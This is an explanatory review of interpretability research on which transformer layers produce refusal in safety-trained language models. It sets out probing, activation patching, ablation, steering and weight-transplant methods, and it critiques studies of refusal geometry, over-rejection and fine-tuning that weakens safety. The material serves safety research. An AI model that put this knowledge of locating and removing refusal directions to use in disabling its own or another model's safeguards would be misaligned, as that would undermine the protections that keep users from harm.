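# Do Particular Layers Cause Refusal in Language Models? Correlational and Causal Evidence

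## What it means for a layer to cause refusal

A language model refuses when it declines a request, typically because the request is harmful. A model that has only learned to predict text will often comply with such a request, and Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, note that the later stages of training largely determine whether and when it refuses. Small further updates to the model can weaken refusal, and carefully written prompts can get around it, so researchers want to know where in the network refusal arises. Several studies point to particular layers. Understanding what that claim means, and what evidence could support it, requires a few concepts from network design and the theory of causation.

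### Layers, the residual stream and refusal training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Between input and prediction lies a stack of layers; the two model families in Zong and colleagues' experiments, with seven and eight billion weights, have 28 and 32 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. This view of the transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In symbols, with $h_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$:

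$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}_l + \mathrm{mlp}_l$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what layer 5 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. The state after layer 20 is therefore a running total, and most of it was already there before layer 20. Someone who says that refusal is "in" layer 20 may mean that it is in this total or in what layer 20 itself adds, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in the other.

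Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed afterward. Activations, including the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes with those weights on a particular prompt.

Developers teach refusal partly through example answers and partly through preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For a harmful prompt the better answer would be a refusal. The common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, fits on one line:

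$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid p)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The loss falls when the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the other, relative to the copy. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more in each update. The formula does not refer to layers, so training may change any weight that helps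 lower the loss, and we cannot tell from the loss alone which layers will change.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. A checkpoint pair is two versions of one model, one from before safety or preference training and one from after. One of Zong and colleagues' pairs is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it that was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. Both have the same architecture, so any difference in behaviour must come from the weights. It comes from the safety training only if the developers did no other training in between.

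### Three questions in one

The question "Where is safety?" combines three questions, and a layer can be the right answer to one without being the right answer to the others.

To find the layers where activations indicate that a prompt is harmful, or that the model is about to refuse, researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier that takes only one layer's activations as input, or a measure of separability, which is a measure of how distinct the activations for two kinds of prompt are at that layer. Harmfulness and upcoming refusal need to be distinguished because a model given a misleading prompt might represent the harm and comply anyway.

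The question may instead be which layers compute refusal, meaning which layers turn the information that a request is harmful into a tendency to decline. Because the residual stream passes information along, a layer can carry this information without having produced or used it. Being able to read the information at a layer is therefore weak evidence about what that layer computes.

Finally, the question may be where training changed the weights. Comparing a checkpoint pair weight by weight shows where they differ, but the size of a change may not indicate how much it matters for refusal. Zong and colleagues ask a more precise question, which is what weights transfer refusal when copied from the safety-trained model into its counterpart. Even a clear answer would not show where refusal is computed. Training might alter an early layer so that it passes a stronger signal to later layers, which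 then produce the refusal using weights that training did not change.

### Correlational and interventional evidence

Correlational evidence relates a model's activations or weights to its behaviour without changing them. Interventional evidence comes from changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate the difference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't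 show that the layer is *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

A probe can mislead by recovering information from a unit that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network that adds three digits. Its three internal units hold the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the third digit. The output copies only the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit always recovers the partial sum perfectly, yet setting that unit to any other value would leave the output at 6.

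Papers often describe correlational evidence in causal terms. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, since words such as "encodes" and "mediates" are often used loosely. That seems fair, but readers still have to check what the researchers did to the model before taking such a verb at face value.

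### Mediation

Most causal claims about layers and refusal depend on the exact meaning of "mediates." A harmful prompt makes the model refuse, and a layer mediates refusal if that effect passes through what the layer computes. The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from each patient but giving as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. To isolate the rest of the drug's effect, he imagines giving the drug but keeping aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug.

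For a language model, let the prompt take the place of the drug, with 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless counterpart. Let $M$ be the output of the layer under study, with $M_1$ and $M_0$ its values on the two prompts, and let $Y$ be some measure of refusal. $Y_{1,M_0}$ is then the refusal that results from the harmful prompt when the layer's output comes from the harmless one. Averaged over many prompts, the effects are:

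$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect:}\quad & \mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0]\\
\text{Natural direct effect:}\quad & \mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,M_0}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0]\\
\text{Natural indirect effect:}\quad & \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,M_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0]
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect runs through the layer, while the direct effect bypasses it. In a linear system the two add up to the total effect, but Pearl showed that in general they do not. The total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from harmful to harmless. Neural networks are not linear, so the direct effect may be large even when the layer's indirect effect is large.

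In medicine these quantities are hard to measure, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to gender bias in language models, where one can run the same sentence repeatedly under any intervention. After the words "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would have had under "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This change is an indirect effect, and they list a full layer as another possible mediator. The direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total in their data, but this need not hold for refusal. They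 called the result surprising for a nonlinear model.

A refusal study replaces the nurse and the man with a harmless and a harmful prompt, and the ratio of pronouns with a measure of refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses the difference in logits (a model's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities) between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. Researchers can also choose different mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies causal interpretability research by the unit each study uses as a mediator. For refusal, the main options are a layer and a direction in activation space.

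Saying that a layer *computes* refusal is a stronger claim than saying that some effect passes through it. Causal abstraction, a method from Geiger and colleagues, specifies what the stronger claim requires. The method starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and matches each variable in the model to a location in the network. To test this example, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at the partial sum's location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If that location holds the partial sum, the network must output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis holds only if such predictions are correct for every pair of inputs.

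This test is hard to pass because the third number must stay the same. A hypothesis about refusal with the single variable "harmful or not" has no counterpart to the third number, so its test is much easier to pass. A stricter version would also predict what the swap leaves unchanged, such as the topic of the answer.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for refusal if removing it removes the refusal, and sufficient if supplying it produces refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither property implies the other and that tests for the two are not symmetric. In their example, a component C depends on A and B. If C needs both, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a run where both are broken does nothing. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and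 breaking either has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who runs only one kind of test will therefore miss components in one of these two kinds of circuit.

In the notation above, the indirect effect tests sufficiency by putting the layer's output from the harmful run into a harmless run to see whether the model refuses. Testing necessity requires the reverse, putting the harmless run's output into a harmful run. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. On their account, necessity is a claim about a specific prompt, so an average over prompts cannot establish it, and a sufficient component may be only one of several that would each be enough. Necessity for a specific case is easier to test in a network than in a clinic, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the layer's output changed. But they still have to examine the results for each prompt and state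 which parts of the model they held fixed.

Specificity requires that an intervention change refusal and little else, and that equal interventions at other layers not have the same effect. The first condition rules out interventions that stop a model from refusing only because they reduce its output to gibberish. The second requires control layers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how standing instructions change a model's internal workings, includes a simple test of this kind. It measures how much the activations at each layer shift when the instructions are present, but notes that such a shift does not show that a layer is responsible for the change in behaviour. It then restores the original activations, once in the five layers that shifted most and once, as a control, in the five that shifted least. A model passes if the first replacement changes the share of code in its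 output by more than the second, with a margin of 0.01. The test is lenient because the margin is small and each model gets only ten coding queries.

### The interventions

Activation patching saves activations from one run of a model and writes them into another run, usually on a different prompt. The two runs can also come from the two models in a checkpoint pair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only what differs between the runs. So if the harmful prompts are also longer than the harmless ones, or cover different subjects, the patch carries over those differences too.

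Whole-state patching replaces the full residual stream after a layer, so it transfers everything the layers up to that point have written. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses it to put the state from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one.

Layer-output patching replaces only what one layer, or its attention or MLP part alone, adds to the stream. The researcher can then let the later layers recompute on the changed stream or freeze them at their original values. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the measured effect the total effect of the layer's output if the later layers recompute, and its direct effect if they are frozen. This direct effect runs straight from the layer to the model's output, whereas the direct effect in the formulas above is the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the layer.

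Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. For refusal, that vector is usually the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

Layer ablation replaces a layer's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the last, because zero is an arbitrary value and can push the network into states that never arise in ordinary use.

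In a weight transplant, researchers copy the weights of chosen layers from one checkpoint of a pair into the other and test the hybrid. Zong and colleagues picked 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark that the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its counterpart answered. When they copied all of RealSafe-R1-7B's MLP weights into the counterpart, the hybrid refused 19 of the 30 prompts. When they copied the attention weights instead, it refused 5.

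Layer-restricted training repeats the training while updating only chosen layers, or all layers except those. It shows whether the chosen layers can learn refusal, or whether the rest of the network can learn it while they stay fixed. Unrestricted training may have produced refusal differently.

### A three-layer toy model

A three-layer toy model shows how these tests can give conflicting results. Its input $x$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and its residual stream has three slots, $a$, $r$ and $b$, which all start at zero. Layer 1 reads the prompt and writes $a = x$. Layer 2 writes $r = 2a$. Layer 3 is a backup that makes up any shortfall in layer 2's output by writing $b = \max(0,\ 2a - r)$. The model refuses if $r + b$ is at least 1.

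| Run | a | r | b | r + b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmful prompt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmful, layer 1 ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmful, layer 2 ablated | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmful, layer 3 ablated | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmful, layers 2 and 3 ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmless, whole state patched after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
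| Harmless, layer 1 output patched, later layers recompute | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmless, layer 1 output patched, later layers frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmless, layer 2 output patched | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmless, layer 3 output patched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

A probe can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts after every layer. On a harmful prompt, the stream is (1, 0, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 2, 0) after layers 2 and 3, while on a harmless prompt it is always (0, 0, 0). The slot for $a$ is enough to distinguish them, so the probe is perfect even after layer 3, which writes zero on both prompts.

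If layer 2 is ablated, the model still refuses, because the backup in layer 3 activates with $b = 2$. If only layer 3 is ablated, the model also still refuses, because the backup was inactive. The refusal ends only when both layers are removed. A researcher who removed one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters and would be left with layer 1, which only detects harm. McGrath and colleagues use an even smaller model to make the same point about self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that has been removed. They observed self-repair in a real language model.

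Whole-state patching from a harmful run produces refusal at every layer, because each patch includes everything written so far. For the same reason, success at a given depth in a real model is a poor guide to which layer caused the refusal. Layer-output patching distinguishes between layers better, but the result depends on whether later layers recompute. If they do, patching layer 1 works as well as patching layer 2, because layer 2 reads the new $a$ and processes it as usual. With the later layers frozen, the patch succeeds only at layer 2. Steering is the least able to distinguish between layers. Adding 1 to the slot for $b$ after layer 3 makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, although that slot holds zero in every ordinary run.

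Under the mediation formulas, too, the whole effect can pass through layer 2 and also bypass it. Let $Y$ be 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance, and take the output of layer 2, $r$, as the mediator. The total effect of a harmful prompt is 1. The direct effect, with the harmful prompt in place and $r$ held at 0, is also 1 because of the backup. The indirect effect, with a harmless prompt and $r$ set to 2, is 1 as well. Pearl's identity still holds, since putting the harmless $r$ into the harmful run has an effect of 0, and 1 − 0 = 1. Researchers who only supplied layer 2's output would conclude that the layer is fully responsible for refusal, while researchers who only removed it would conclude that it is irrelevant, even if both measured correctly.

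Suppose we add an earlier checkpoint to the toy model, from before safety training. In it, layer 1 already wrote $a = x$, having learned from ordinary text what harmful requests look like, and layers 2 and 3 wrote nothing. Safety training changed only layers 2 and 3. Transplanting the trained layer 2 into the earlier checkpoint produces refusal, with $r = 2$, and so does transplanting layer 3 alone, with $b = 2$. Training either layer alone would also have worked. Transplanting layer 1 therefore has no effect, but layer 1 is the only layer whose removal by itself stops the trained model from refusing. Harmfulness can be read from layer 1 onwards, and layer 2 turns it into refusal in every undisturbed run.

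## The case that a few layers carry safety, and that geometry shows which

In the toy model, safety training changed only layers 2 and 3, because layer 1 could already detect harm. Real models may work similarly. Ordinary text contains many harmful requests and refusals, so a model probably represents both before safety training. Safety training may then only have to link the two, and a few layers could be enough for that. If so, most layers should look alike in both checkpoints of a pair, and the layers that differ should be the ones that carry safety. Researchers could find these layers without disabling parts of the model one at a time, by comparing the two checkpoints on the geometry of each layer's activations (how the activations for different prompts lie in relation to one another).

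In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic of this kind for DPO. They compared base and DPO-trained checkpoints in five model families (Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen) and concluded that DPO changes the layers nearest the output and leaves earlier ones largely unchanged. They call SPINAL "a diagnostic, not a causal proof". Still, if preference training changes so few layers, those layers are the obvious place to look for a cause of aligned behaviour, especially since the SPINAL score correlates with safer behaviour.

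### Two measures for each layer

Das and colleagues run a fixed set of prompts through both checkpoints and record the residual stream after every layer, at the last token of the prompt. Their standard setup uses 512 prompts in batches of 64. About 40% of the prompts concern safety and the rest are harmless.

For each layer, a batch gives a matrix with one row per prompt. Subtracting the mean row leaves only the differences between prompts. The singular values of the resulting matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, each measure how strongly the prompts differ along one direction in activation space. The faster these values fall off, the fewer directions are needed to account for nearly all the differences.

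The spectral tail exponent, $\alpha$, summarises how quickly the spectral values fall off. Das and colleagues set aside the largest tenth of the values, plot the logarithm of the rest against the logarithm of their rank $k$, and fit a straight line. If the line fits poorly ($R^2$ below 0.97), they discard the layer. Otherwise they derive $\alpha$ from the slope. They interpret a higher $\alpha$ after DPO as sharpening, meaning that the layer's activations concentrate in fewer directions.

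The other measure follows the model's prediction from layer to layer. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final residual stream by an output matrix and converts the result into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the stream after an earlier layer, a technique they call the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. With $p_l(y)$ for the probability of token $y$ after layer $l$, the Fisher–Rao distance between adjacent layers, divided by $\pi$ so that it lies between 0 and 1, is:

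$$d_l = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\left(\sum_y \sqrt{p_l(y)\,p_{l+1}(y)}\right)$$

If the two predictions are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If they have no token in common, the sum is 0 and the distance is 1. To save computation, Das and colleagues keep only the 2,048 most likely tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I", which opens a refusal, and "Sure". A layer that shifts their probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 covers a distance of 0.30. If the next layer shifts them to 95–5, it covers only 0.06. Short distances in the last layers therefore mean that the prediction has almost settled by then. It may have settled on either token, because a shift from 50–50 to 10–90, in favour of "Sure", also covers a distance of 0.30.

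### Changes in the last ten layers

For a model with $N$ layers, Das and colleagues combine the two measures into an alignment difference:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{align}} = \sum_{l=N-9}^{N}\left[\left(\alpha_l^{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha_l^{\mathrm{base}}\right) - \left(d_l^{\mathrm{DPO}} - d_l^{\mathrm{base}}\right)\right]$$

This measure increases when DPO raises the exponent in the last ten layers and shortens the distances between their predictions. The paper also reports the share of the training signal that went to those layers. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights shows how strongly training pushes on that layer. Each layer's share is the square of its gradient's average size over the last pass through the training data, divided by the total of these squares for all layers.

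| Model | Alignment difference | Gradient share of the last ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.184 | 0.642 |
| Gemma | 0.152 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3 | 0.134 | 0.591 |
| DeepSeek | 0.126 | 0.576 |
| Qwen | 0.119 | 0.562 |

Every difference is positive, and the models rank in the same order in both columns. We would expect this if the geometry changes where training acts most strongly.

Das and colleagues also give a reason why DPO should affect the layers near the output most. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the model makes each of the two answers. The last layers write to the residual stream just before the output matrix turns it into probabilities, so a small change in what they write shifts those probabilities directly. A change in an early layer must first pass through all the later layers. On this account, DPO mainly adjusts the final decision between answers and can leave the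 representations that lead up to it as they are. They allow that other methods, such as training against a separate reward model, may spread the changes over more layers.

The argument is plausible, but a layer closer to the output does not necessarily have a larger gradient. An early layer's contribution also reaches the output matrix, and later layers can amplify it on the way.

The alignment differences are also smaller than they look, because each is a sum over ten layers. The average net change per layer is only 0.012 to 0.018. In the one pair whose components Das and colleagues plot across the whole network, $\alpha$ ranges from about 1.35 to 1.75, so the change is roughly 1% of the exponent's value. They give no margins of error for the differences.

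A bigger problem is that the sum leaves out the earlier layers. A model whose first twenty layers had changed twice as much would get the same result, so a positive alignment difference cannot show that the change is concentrated at the end. Showing that requires measurements at every depth. Das and colleagues report such measurements for Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version. They find that $\alpha$ shifts across the whole network, with the largest shifts in the late layers.

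The gradient share covers the whole network, but squaring inflates it. If a 32-layer model had gradients twice as large in the last ten layers as elsewhere, the share of those ten would be 48% without squaring and 65% with it, which is close to the reported value for Phi-2. An appendix to *SPINAL* gives the formula without the square.

### Two meanings of a rising exponent

The conclusion that DPO concentrates activations in fewer directions depends on how $\alpha$ is calculated from the slope of the line. In the abstract, $\alpha$ is the slope with its sign reversed. In the methods section, it is the reciprocal of that value, from the model $\sigma_k \approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}$. A steeper line therefore means a larger $\alpha$ under the first definition and a smaller $\alpha$ under the second.

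Two artificial spectra make this easy to check. The singular values fall as $k^{-1/2}$ in one and faster, as $k^{-1}$, in the other. With 64 singular values, *SPINAL*'s formula for the effective number of directions gives 13.8 for the slower spectrum and 2.5 for the faster one. A measure of sharpening should therefore be higher for the faster spectrum.

| Definition of $\alpha$ in *SPINAL* | $\sigma_k = k^{-1/2}$ | $\sigma_k = k^{-1}$ | A rise means |
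|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: slope with the sign reversed | 0.5 | 1 | fewer directions |
| Introduction: exponent of the density of singular values | 3 | 2 | more directions |
| Methods: reciprocal of the slope | 2 | 1 | more directions |
| Appendix on fitting: reciprocal, using squared singular values | 1 | 0.5 | more directions |

Only the abstract's definition fits Das and colleagues' interpretation in the main text. In their appendix, they note that $\alpha$ rises when the tail falls more slowly. They also treat singular values and their squares as interchangeable there, although squaring doubles the slope and so halves its reciprocal.

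In the summary posted with their paper, Das and colleagues say that a higher score means the tail decays faster and the activations contract into fewer directions. This shows what they intended, but not which formula produced the reported values, and no revised version that settles this seems to have appeared. If the code followed the methods section, a rise in $\alpha$ would mean that DPO made the late layers *less* concentrated.

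The direction of the change is in doubt, and its location is only partly reliable because taking reciprocals gives some layers more weight than others. If DPO steepens one layer's slope from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's from 1.0 to 1.1, the slopes change equally, but the reciprocals fall by 0.33 and 0.09, so the first layer seems to have changed almost four times as much. The Fisher–Rao distances do not have this problem.

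The combined SPINAL score is a weighted sum of the alignment difference (weight 0.4), a measure of how smoothly the two quantities change over the last ten layers (0.2) and the gradient share (0.3). With these weights, the values for Phi-2 add up to about 0.44, but the reported score is 0.779. A table of control tests still has placeholders where the results should be. One of these tests is a comparison with a model tuned only on harmless data, which would help show whether the pattern is related to safety or follows from fine-tuning in general.

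### Which layers are the last ten?

Das and colleagues describe the affected region both as layers 21 to 30 and as the last ten layers. These are the same layers only in a model with 30 layers. Llama 3 8B and Phi-2 have 32 layers, so their last ten are layers 23 to 32, and the range 21 to 30 omits the two layers closest to the output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Zong and colleagues used, has 28 layers, so its last ten are layers 19 to 28 and it has no layer 29 or 30. Gemma 2B has 18 layers, so it has none of layers 21 to 30.

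It is hard to tell how much this affects the results, because it is unclear which models Das and colleagues tested. The appendix to *SPINAL* lists Llama-3 8B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, but the results omit Mistral and add DeepSeek and Qwen. The results table also has "Gemma 3" instead of Gemma 2B. A heatmap shows values for layers 21 to 30 in all five models, with the strongest effects in layers 27 to 30. Das and colleagues may have rescaled the layer numbers, but they do not mention it.

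The meaning of the gradient shares also depends on a model's depth. If training pushed equally on every layer, the last ten layers of a 32-layer model would receive 31% of the gradient. Phi-2's 64% is about twice that. In an 18-layer model, the last ten would receive 56%, so if the Gemma in the results is Gemma 2B, its 61% is little evidence of concentration. It is also unclear where these shares came from. Calculating them requires logs from the DPO training run, but the trained models on the list are public releases by other developers, and some may not have been trained with DPO.

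### Safety layers in the middle

Other geometric work places safety in the middle of the network. *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that a small, unbroken block of layers distinguishes malicious prompts from normal ones. The study compared the activations of different prompts within one aligned model, so it did not need a pair of checkpoints.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) summarizes the method Li and colleagues used. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between activations for harmful and ordinary prompts, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. They found that certain middle layers begin to separate the two kinds of prompt. To narrow down the range, they scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and observed how this changed over-rejection,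 the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The scaling step provides a stronger kind of evidence than SPINAL's because it changes the model and measures behaviour. A change in over-rejection shows that the scaled layers affect refusal. It is weaker evidence that they recognise harm, since a layer could make the model more or less inclined to refuse whether or not the request is harmful.

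Later work has repeated the comparison of activations. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) measures the angle between two prompts' states at the last token, for pairs of normal prompts and for pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. The normal pairs serve as a baseline, because two normal prompts also differ from each other. The angles for the two kinds of pair were almost the same in the earliest layers, but the gap between them widened steeply from the middle layers on and then levelled off. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to models that reason before answering. It uses 500 pairs of each kind, adds pairs of two harmful prompts, and takes measurements at the start of the reasoning and at the final answer.

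The residual stream passes information on from layer to layer, so the levelling off is expected, and the method can show only where a distinction first appears. The 2025 study took its normal prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and its malicious ones from jailbreak attacks. Jailbreak prompts often differ from everyday instructions in length and style, so the gap may also partly reflect how the prompts are written. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about mismatched prompts applies here too.

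Safety layers have also proved useful in practice. The conference version of Li and colleagues' *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* includes a method that freezes these layers while the rest of the model learns a new task, which preserved safety significantly better than full fine-tuning. This supports the claim that the layers matter for refusal, but freezing any large block might also limit the damage, and only a comparison with the same number of frozen layers elsewhere could rule that out. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations in "safety-sensitive" layers to find harmless-looking training examples that would weaken safety. Removing those examples reduced the harm done by fine-tuning, but this filtering could work even if the layers play no part in producing refusals.

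*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of eight languages, also favours the late layers. Signals for harmful and harmless prompts never peaked in the early layers of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models tested. Both signals peaked in the late layers in all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma, and in five in Llama. Llama also had isolated peaks before the late layers, such as the one for harmful English prompts at layer 19. The paper infers that "safety computation" in Qwen and Gemma happens in the late layers. But a signal may peak well after the layer that computed it.

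These findings can all be true. Li and colleagues searched for the depth at which an aligned model begins to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Das and colleagues searched for the depth at which DPO had changed the model most. As in the toy model, these may be different layers. A real model could detect harm halfway through and produce a refusal near the end. If so, the two studies do not confirm each other, because they support claims about different layers with different functions.

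Some layers may also stand out regardless of what a model learns. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) identifies critical layers before fine-tuning by tracking how representations change from layer to layer. It measures this with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. If a network has such layers from the start, a study that finds a large change there after safety training may have found the places where the network changes most easily. This is another reason why the missing comparison with a model tuned on harmless data matters.

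### Six ways of training on preferences

If preference training leaves a typical geometric mark, different training methods should leave similar ones. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested six methods, including DPO, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each prompt, they took the activations at the end of the preferred answer and subtracted those at the end of the rejected one. They trained a probe at every layer to tell this difference from its negative. If a probe succeeds, the activations at that layer distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

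The probes worked best in the early-middle or middle-late layers. The effect of training varied with the method. Preferred and rejected answers became easier to separate after training with KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad, or GRPO, which scores several answers to a prompt against one another. PPO and SimPO had little effect. DPO and ORPO, which combines preference training with learning from example answers, made the answers harder to separate in Llama and Qwen.

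Sinha and colleagues also compared features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations of both checkpoints. DPO mainly rotated the features that the checkpoints had in common, while ORPO weakened them. Llama's score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers, rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO but fell to 2.12 after ORPO. Separability dropped in both cases, so no one could have told from the geometry alone which model still worked.

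Sinha and colleagues describe their tools as "feature-level diagnostics" and do not claim to have found the components responsible. Their results also do not directly contradict SPINAL. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset about general answer quality rather than refusal specifically. They started from instruction-trained models and updated only the attention weights, through small add-on matrices. Full DPO training on refusals could leave a different pattern. But the study gives reason to doubt that preference training has a single characteristic geometry, even when the method is the same, because DPO affected separability differently in SmolLM3 than in the other two models.

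### How the wording of refusals shapes geometry

The most direct evidence on how training produces refusal geometry comes from OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used 60 harmful prompts to estimate the refusal direction in each checkpoint. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, it refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction lowered refusal. The direction stayed much the same through DPO and the later stages, but removing it lowered refusal more in those checkpoints.

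Most of the refusal geometry in this model was in place before DPO began, so a comparison of checkpoints from before and after DPO would not have shown it. The location also differs: the directions with the largest effect on refusal came from the middle of the network, in layers 7 to 10 of 16. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data and objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one stage.

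Labunets then asks why refusal should depend on so few directions, and finds part of the answer in how refusals begin. Consider the loss on the first token of a refusal. With $W$ for the output matrix, $p$ for the model's predicted probabilities and $w_r$ for the column of $W$ that belongs to the refusal token $r$, the gradient at the last layer's activation is:

$$g = Wp - w_r$$

Training moves the activation roughly in the opposite direction, towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, as in "I'm sorry", $w_r$ is the same each time and all harmful prompts receive a similar push. If the openings vary, the pushes point in different directions.

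Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if everything lies along a single direction and grows as more directions matter. It would be 4.7 and 1.6 for the two artificial spectra above. A table that records only the first token of each training refusal has a stable rank of 1 if all the refusals start alike, and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings. The activations are much more concentrated. Those for harmful prompts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 when measured from the average harmless prompt.

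In one experiment, Labunets kept the model fixed and paired the same 80 harmful prompts with up to 16 refusal openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients from the last layer back to layer 7, where it was on average 2.3 times as high as at the last layer. The wording of the training answers can therefore influence the training signal far from the output. This complicates the argument that preference training should act near the output, since a loss computed there may still shape refusal in the middle layers.

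In another experiment, Labunets tested the idea by training the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 openings, and compared the versions once each had reached a refusal rate of about 60%. More varied openings raised the stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and made removing a single direction less effective at reducing refusal.

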